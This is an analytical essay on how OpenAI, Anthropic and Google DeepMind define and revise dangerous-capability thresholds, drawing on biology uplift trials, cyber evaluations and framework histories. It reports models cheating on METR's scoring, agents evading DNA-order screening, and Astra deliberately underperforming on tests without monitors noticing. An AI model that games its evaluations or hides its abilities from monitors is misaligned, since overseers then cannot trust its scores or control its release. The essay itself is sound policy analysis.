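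The hypothesis about laboratory skills could become outdated too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments, writing code for laboratory robots, and evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts written by one of OpenAI's older models assembled DNA correctly. If robots do more of the physical work, a novice's clumsiness will be less of an obstacle, and a test of troubleshooting advice will measure the wrong thing.

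OpenAI had even less basis for setting thresholds at the Critical level in biology, which covers models that help experts create new threats or do all the work themselves. It described setting thresholds for its three new tests as difficult, and chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the thresholds on all three tests and on a fourth that OpenAI had used before. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations affect a protein, against a threshold of 0.60.

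OpenAI was also retiring two older tests. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without knowing how many did. A label that OpenAI had accidentally left in the test environment let some versions of the model infer that there was only one. OpenAI still ran the old tests on Astra and published the results next to the new ones, which is a small bridging study. Astra was below the threshold on both sets, so switching tests didn't change its classification.

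### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The weakest step in testing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is probably inferring from its answers that a person could succeed with its help. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This doesn't show whether someone who has never worked in a laboratory could make an experiment work using o3.

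Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants had no instructions for the experiments, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

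The main outcome was whether participants completed all three tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

People with AI did better on some of the parts. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. The researchers later combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI moderately reducing the chance of success or more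 than doubling it.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it couldn't reliably detect a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

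The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to check, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might practise more or already know more biology. But the participants had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, particularly because newer models and tools may help more.

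The result seems to conflict with a study of eight sets of computer-based biology problems, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, the measured uplift depends heavily on which steps toward a weapon a test covers, and a developer that tests only the digital steps will probably overestimate how much a novice can do.

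The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, describes a study in which novices used either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but it acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier, which make the result inconclusive. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can show whether Beam adds to the danger from existing models, but not how much either model adds to an internet search. Using an existing model as the baseline can lead to risk creep.

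Even with an exact figure for uplift, estimating how much actual harm would follow from laboratory success would require judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect. But the same kinds of forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27% for the two groups in the trial, so their outbreak estimate, which is harder to check, deserves some caution.

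### Cheating on the test

A result can also depend on how the testers score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

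A model that tricks the scoring program hasn't done the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates what it can do. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. For some dangers, finding a way around the rules is itself the ability that matters. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, this scoring decision alone would have determined whether Sol crossed it.

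### "Cannot rule out"

Developers often have to decide before their tests are conclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

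OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Before it had finished testing, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all uses in which the model acts on its own, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

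A rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer needs evidence that the model is safe before it can skip them. Whether a clean test result is strong enough evidence depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 30 of every 100 models at this stage have a dangerous ability, and the tests detect it in 80% of those models and never raise a false alarm. Of the 76 models with a clean result, six are dangerous, or about 8%. If the tests detect only half, 15 of 85 are dangerous, or about 18%. A developer that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should apply the safeguards when the chance of danger is above 10%, so a clean result would be enough to skip them with the better tests but not with the worse ones.

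The phrase doesn't specify a probability. It applies both to a model that probably isn't dangerous but hasn't been tested well and to one that has done alarmingly well on almost everything. Astra was closer to the second, since OpenAI cited strong performance. The rule needs a stated level of confidence to be a real threshold. Without one, a company that can never rule anything out would have to apply its strictest safeguards to every model, and a company that is easily satisfied could rule out almost anything.

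OpenAI resolved the uncertainty in less than four weeks. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser's security and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

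These results are much more direct evidence of danger than the biology scores, because a working attack on a real browser is an example of the capability OpenAI wants to detect, while a correct answer about a failed experiment is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is probably why the company could move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in cybersecurity, while in biology it still treats Astra as High only as a precaution and says that laboratory studies may change its mind. The cybersecurity decision still involved some judgement, because the definition requires success against many critical systems and the announcement described attacks on one browser and one operating system. The tests also do not show how often criminals would get past the safeguards or how quickly defenders would repair the flaws.

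Future models may be harder to clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing, at least when researchers push it to evade them. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra did this on its own in the tests of dangerous abilities. But if a model can hide its abilities, a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe, while a successful attack is still just as strong evidence that it is dangerous.

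OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for companies that use Astra through their own software, the task stops.

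## How AI developers have changed their thresholds

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, which OpenAI itself had defined. Companies with safety frameworks can change their thresholds at any time. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026.

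A company can change the threshold at which it counts a model as dangerous, or change what it does about models that cross it. Similarly, a town can raise a speed limit or reduce the fine for speeding. Drivers may go faster after either change, but evidence that the road is safe at higher speeds supports only raising the limit.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which described both how dangerous a model was and how much protection it needed. In version 2.0, from October 2024, ASLs described only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds specified when a model needed them. One threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially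 improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

In its model reports, Anthropic now labels two successors to these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, defines them without the labels. CB-1 still concerns people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree, but it is narrower than its predecessor because it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

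The change from CBRN-4 to CB-2 is harder to classify, partly because it came in two steps. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the threshold for state programmes with one for new chemical and biological weapons. The new threshold covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic revised that wording in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that could use the model to design, test and deploy a weapon that would otherwise have required one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

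A model might let a state laboratory finish its existing work in half the time but be unable to replace its best scientist. That model plausibly crosses CBRN-4 but not the current threshold. Another model might be able to replace such a scientist for a private team but add little to a state programme that already employs several. That model crosses the current threshold but might not have crossed CBRN-4. The February version made the threshold easier to cross by considering teams with fewer resources than a state, and the May version made it harder to cross by requiring the model to replace an expert instead of just helping.

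In the May wording, Anthropic also fixes the baseline by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This prevents the gradual increase in risk that a moving baseline allows. But the threshold now depends on the claim that scarce expertise is the main obstacle to an attack. If the main obstacle is instead obtaining materials or avoiding detection, a model could cross the threshold without making an attack much more likely.

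### Anthropic's AI research thresholds

Anthropic has had more trouble defining the point at which AI dangerously speeds up AI research. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. By version 2.0, it had concluded that these abilities didn't require stronger safeguards at the level it first considered, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more tests instead. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, since progress might then outpace anyone's ability to test for new risks.

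In the same revision, Anthropic relaxed some testing rules that it had failed to meet. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that frequent deadlines led to rushed, worse tests.

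In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It added that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had reached the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold.

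Dropping the threshold changed less than it might seem, although the timing looks bad. If a model had reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to identify the risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The current policy also has a separate category for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers models with only a moderate ability to act on their own, so Anthropic may have to report on misalignment earlier than before. But dropping the threshold removed a fairly concrete line that outsiders could have tried to check.

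Anthropic kept the threshold for dramatic acceleration but reworded it twice in 2026. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant the pace of progress.

Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that progress is proportional to the square root of research effort multiplied by computing power. If AI doubles what researchers get done while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers would need to become four times as productive to double the pace. Anthropic presented the edit as mainly a clarification, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its change log. The edit raised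 the threshold a good deal for anyone who had read it as being about productivity.

Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace of progress with an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, multiplying effective computing by 9. At twice that pace, two ordinary years' progress happens in one, so effective computing is multiplied by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

### The July 2026 wording

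In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown in everything else. It gave two reasons: the slowdown could continue to cancel out AI's contribution, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. Progress must now be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at least twice as fast as in the fastest extended period (three or more generations of models) it has observed without such help.

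The figures below are invented and measure progress in points a year:

| Situation | Pace now | Expected pace without AI | Fastest earlier pace without AI | At least double both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress takes off | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 12 | 6 | 12 | No |
| Progress speeds up after an unusually fast earlier period | 20 | 9 | 14 | No |

Anthropic wanted to exclude the middle case. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway growth, but AI already accounts for half of the progress in this case, and the pace could rise quickly if the slowdown ended. In the last case, progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the model stays below the threshold because the threshold requires both comparisons and progress was also fast in one past period.

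Doubling the pace meets the threshold only if AI, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

Critics could cite what happened next as evidence that Anthropic moves its thresholds when they become inconvenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at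 less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a second report by METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The post also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. More data can't remove all of the uncertainty, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

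Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, without rewording it again. Eight days earlier, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, the new determination appeared in an amended share prospectus and rested on what Anthropic expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected acceleration.

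So the July revision didn't keep the threshold out of reach for long, which counts against the idea that Anthropic designed it to do so. It may still have delayed the determination, but checking this would require assessing the July models under the earlier wording with data that Anthropic has not released. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing Anthropic's account of its most disputed threshold.

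### OpenAI's change from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium capability levels and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI says a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new routes. The change had little effect on the company's decisions, since neither Low nor Medium had prevented a release, but the public lost a rough scale of how models were progressing before they became dangerous.

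OpenAI's old framework set the limit for release at medium risk, measured after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, but the contrast is a little misleading because the new rating doesn't take safeguards into account. Suppose a model can help a novice make a known virus, and its filters reliably block such requests. Under the old framework, OpenAI could rate it High before safeguards and Medium after them, then release it. Under the new one, the model has High capability regardless of its filters, and OpenAI can release it if the filters reduce the risk enough. The outcome is the same unless OpenAI's standard for "enough" is looser than its old standard for Medium.

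*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, complained that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. It also noted that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capability. OpenAI needed a response sixteen months later, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

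OpenAI revised its framework when a model was close to the old threshold. In February 2025 it had written that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would put them at High. The new framework still required stronger protection once a model reached High, so OpenAI did not avoid the threshold by rewriting it. In July 2025 it treated a model as High in biology for the first time, under the new rules.

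OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It planned to address persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may suit the problem better, but no level of persuasive ability now triggers the framework's safeguards. OpenAI had rated some earlier models Medium for persuasion and none High, so the change didn't allow the release of any model that the old rules would have held back.

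OpenAI moved some other dangers into a research group, for which it was still developing tests and accounts of how harm would occur. These included nuclear and radiological threats, and models that copy themselves, work on their own for long periods, deliberately underperform, or undermine safeguards. The group resembles the DSM's list of conditions for further study. It sets out what researchers should examine, but no particular test result requires OpenAI to act.

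News reports in August 2026 described plans to rewrite the framework again. OpenAI still used the existing levels when it classified Astra on 1 September.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It has changed both the areas they cover and how it defines them:

| Version | Critical capability levels |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Models that acquire resources and copy themselves; help for amateurs and for experts with biological threats; automated cyberattacks; help for amateurs with cyberattacks; two levels of automated AI research |
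| February 2025 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automated cyberattacks; help with cyberattacks; accelerated and automated AI research; two levels of reasoning that could let a model deceive its developers |
| September 2025 | Much the same areas, with a single level for cyberattacks and a new one for harmful manipulation |
| April 2026 | Adds "tracked capability levels" in certain areas alongside the critical ones |

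The February 2025 change dropped self-copying as a separate area and widened the biological threshold to include other weapons. Anthropic later narrowed its own thresholds by removing radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large enough scale to cause severe harm. Neither company had a well-established account of how persuasive AI would lead to catastrophe. Their opposite decisions probably reflect different views about what belongs in a framework for severe risks.

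Google DeepMind (2025) said it sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, which suggests that the definitions now cover fewer cases. In August it had reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level for weapons, so the revision was relevant to existing models as well as future ones. But Google DeepMind also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so the exact threshold matters less.

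### The changes compared

The table covers the main changes to thresholds, not to responses:

| Developer and date | Old wording | New wording | Effect | Reason given | Was a model near the old line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Self-copying requires stronger safeguards | Self-copying prompts more tests | Loosened | The ability did not require those safeguards | Unclear |
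| Anthropic, October 2024 | None for AI research | AI that significantly advances AI development | Added | Progress could outpace testing | New line |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | One AI research threshold | Entry-level automation; dramatic acceleration | Split | To clarify which abilities need which safeguards | Unclear |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No threshold for state weapons programmes | Substantial help for moderately resourced states | Added | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | New line |
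| OpenAI, April 2025 | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Dropped two levels | To tie levels to specific commitments | Yes, near High in biology |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion has risk levels | No persuasion threshold | Dropped | Other company rules cover it | No, Medium at most |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Broader definitions | Sharper definitions | Clarified, probably loosened | To focus on critical threats | Yes, early warning for weapons |
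| Anthropic, February 2026 | Automate an entry-level researcher | No such threshold | Dropped | Part of a complete rewrite | Yes, hard to rule out |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Substantial help for moderately resourced states | Significant help with new chemical or biological weapons for groups such as moderately resourced teams | Replaced, now covers smaller groups | Part of a complete rewrite | Unclear |
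| Anthropic, April 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Double the pace, not productivity | Clarified, tougher to meet | Readers found it ambiguous | Unclear |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Significant help for groups such as moderately resourced teams | Replace scarce experts for a well-funded team | Clarified, probably tougher to meet | Better match to the threat | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the pace, baseline unclear | Double both the expected and the fastest past pace | Clarified, tougher to meet | To exclude steady progress | Yes, METR's 1.97 |

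Developers made several changes when a model was near the existing threshold, and most of these changes removed a threshold or made it harder to cross. Convenience would explain this pattern, but so would people noticing faults in a definition only when they have to apply it to a close case. For example, the exact meaning of "double the rate of progress" becomes an urgent question only when a model is near that threshold, such as at 1.97 times the rate.

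A bridging study, which classifies the same model under the old and new wordings, would help outsiders tell whether the change let the developer escape the old rule. If the classifications match, it did not. If they differ, the developer would have to defend the new one openly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most criticised change in any of the frameworks concerned how a developer would respond to dangerous capabilities. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

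Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the AI research threshold:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
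| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one most people worry about, and it is also the most likely when companies keep their work secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its policy reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule for Critical capability, under which uncertainty about the model led to more protection. Anthropic is released from its promise to wait when it is uncertain about competitors.

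Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic of giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints his criticism in a list of complaints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the list as a whole by citing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering questions about biology. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't replace a commitment, because a company can be careful for years and then change its mind when caution becomes more expensive.

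In the policy itself, Anthropic gave a more direct answer. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. This argument has some force, but it depends on predicting that competitors won't slow down too and that governments won't step in. When it changed the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The old pledge would also have been most valuable in such a situation, since a company doesn't need a pledge to make it stop when it has little to lose by stopping.

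The documents clearly support the critics' account of this change, that Anthropic withdrew a unilateral promise before competition had forced it to choose. The documents don't show that the company planned to act less carefully, and in version 3.1 it stated that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic's conduct after it declared the research threshold met fits that wording. According to the policy, crossing the threshold leads to ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, systematic checks for misalignment, stronger tests of safeguards, and public reports, but not automatically to a pause. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic nevertheless slowed its work on new models, with a six-week delay until January. It would then review the delay and extend it if unsatisfied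 with its progress.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law that applied to every company would address the competitive problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. Until such a law exists, Anthropic mostly decides for itself how long to wait.

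### Weaker protection at the same threshold

A developer can also keep its threshold but reduce the protection required for models that cross it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

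Anthropic reasoned that CBRN-3 was about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, than through theft. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but if even one employee stole a copy and published it, anyone could use it without safeguards, and Anthropic could not take it back.

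OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards in response to competitors' actions. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under the framework's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the competitor's system existed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

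These conditions make the clause less permissive than it first appears, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. OpenAI could let its filters drop to 60% and still be more protective than the competitor. It would have to argue that attackers can already get what they want from the other model. If other companies used the same reasoning, each release with weak safeguards would make the next one easier to justify.

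### Rules for changing a framework

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, must propose any change to it. The board must approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. Anthropic promises to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and to record what has changed. It doesn't require changes to meet a particular standard of evidence or to be reviewed by outside experts beforehand. The DSM committees require both for major proposals.

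Laws and official codes add some duties:

| Rule | Notice | Reasons | Outside review before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | On or before the effective date | Change log of differences | Consultation with the Trust only |
| California's SB 53 | Within 30 days of a material change | Published justification | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | To the EU's AI Office within five business days | Change log explaining how and why | Not required |

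SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. The EU Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the AI Office can question changes it doesn't like. None of these rules prevents a developer from raising a threshold while a model is close to it, but they do require the developer to explain the change, usually after the decision.

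Companies' use of separate documents for legal compliance may weaken even this duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the requirements in California and the EU. It kept the *Preparedness Framework*, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has separate compliance documents. Calvin complained that Anthropic's version was weaker than its main policy and contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. If a threshold appears only in the voluntary document, a developer could argue that the law doesn't require it to justify changing that threshold.

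Whether Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report can also depend on the threshold. It must get one if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. So when Anthropic made that threshold harder to meet in July 2026, it also narrowed the circumstances in which it had to get a review. It invited METR to review the August report, though on an ordinary reading of the policy it did not have to. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

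## Whether the case for slow revision carries over to AI

Frances would probably have told AI developers to revise their thresholds less often. But he and the other psychiatrists were writing about mental illness, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference, and some of the arguments carry over much better than others.

### Comparing new results with old ones

Frances's worry about lost comparisons carries over only weakly. Psychiatrists have decades of studies based on DSM criteria, and they can't go back to the patients of 1994 and ask about a symptom nobody recorded. AI developers have only a few years of test results to lose, and a developer that keeps a copy of an old model can run new tests on it.

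Some evidence is harder to replace. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks in a laboratory, so a developer couldn't easily repeat it for every earlier model. Continuity also helps outsiders check on a developer, though it matters less if the developer runs both the old and new tests on its next model.

Comparisons between companies are already difficult. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected criticisms of the safety frameworks as of January 2025. One was that the wording was so loose that observers could reasonably disagree about, for example, what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. In psychiatric terms, such a threshold has low reliability. The British government had recommended thresholds that observers with the same information would agree on.

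Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted standards bodies to draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Switching to such a list would break the continuity of each company's own results, but it would let outsiders compare the companies. Comparability is therefore a reason to make a large change in this case.

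### Who reacts to a new threshold

DSM-IV's effects were hard to foresee partly because so many people use the manual without having helped to write it. Far fewer people apply an AI threshold. The company that writes the definition usually also applies it, to a small number of models a year. AI therefore has no close equivalent to thousands of busy doctors using a definition loosely, but a company that applies its own rule can interpret it to suit a planned release.

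Other people will still react to a revision. If one developer raises its threshold, competitors may cite the change as a reason to raise theirs. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar danger in choosing a baseline. If companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Legislators may also put parts of the companies' policies into regulation, as Pistillo expected they might, and one company's definition could then affect what the law requires of others. A lower threshold can also backfire if the new safeguards block legitimate work and customers move to a less careful company.

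In Phillips and colleagues, Frances listed what a committee would need to know before it could weigh the risks and benefits of a change. His questions have fairly close counterparts in AI:

| Question about a diagnosis | Question about an AI threshold | What a developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| How many more people will get it, and how many of them wrongly? | How many more models will cross the line, and how many of them are harmless? | The number of models, by retesting them; much less about which are harmless |
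| How effective is treatment? | How many attackers will the safeguards stop? | A rough answer, by paying experts to attack the safeguards |
| How harmful is treatment? | How much legitimate work will the safeguards block? | A fairly good answer, by checking a sample of blocked requests |
| What happens without treatment? | What would attackers do with an unprotected model? | Very little |

The developer can learn more about the harm from being too strict than about the harm from being too lenient. If it revises its threshold only in response to what it can measure, it will tend to loosen the threshold.

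Setting a threshold too high may also be harder to correct than setting it too low. A developer that sets its threshold too low can raise it next month and compensate customers. If it sets the threshold too high and someone steals a poorly protected model, it can't get the copies back. Frances's point about unforeseen effects is therefore a much better argument against loosening an AI threshold than against tightening one.

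### Validators for a disaster that hasn't happened

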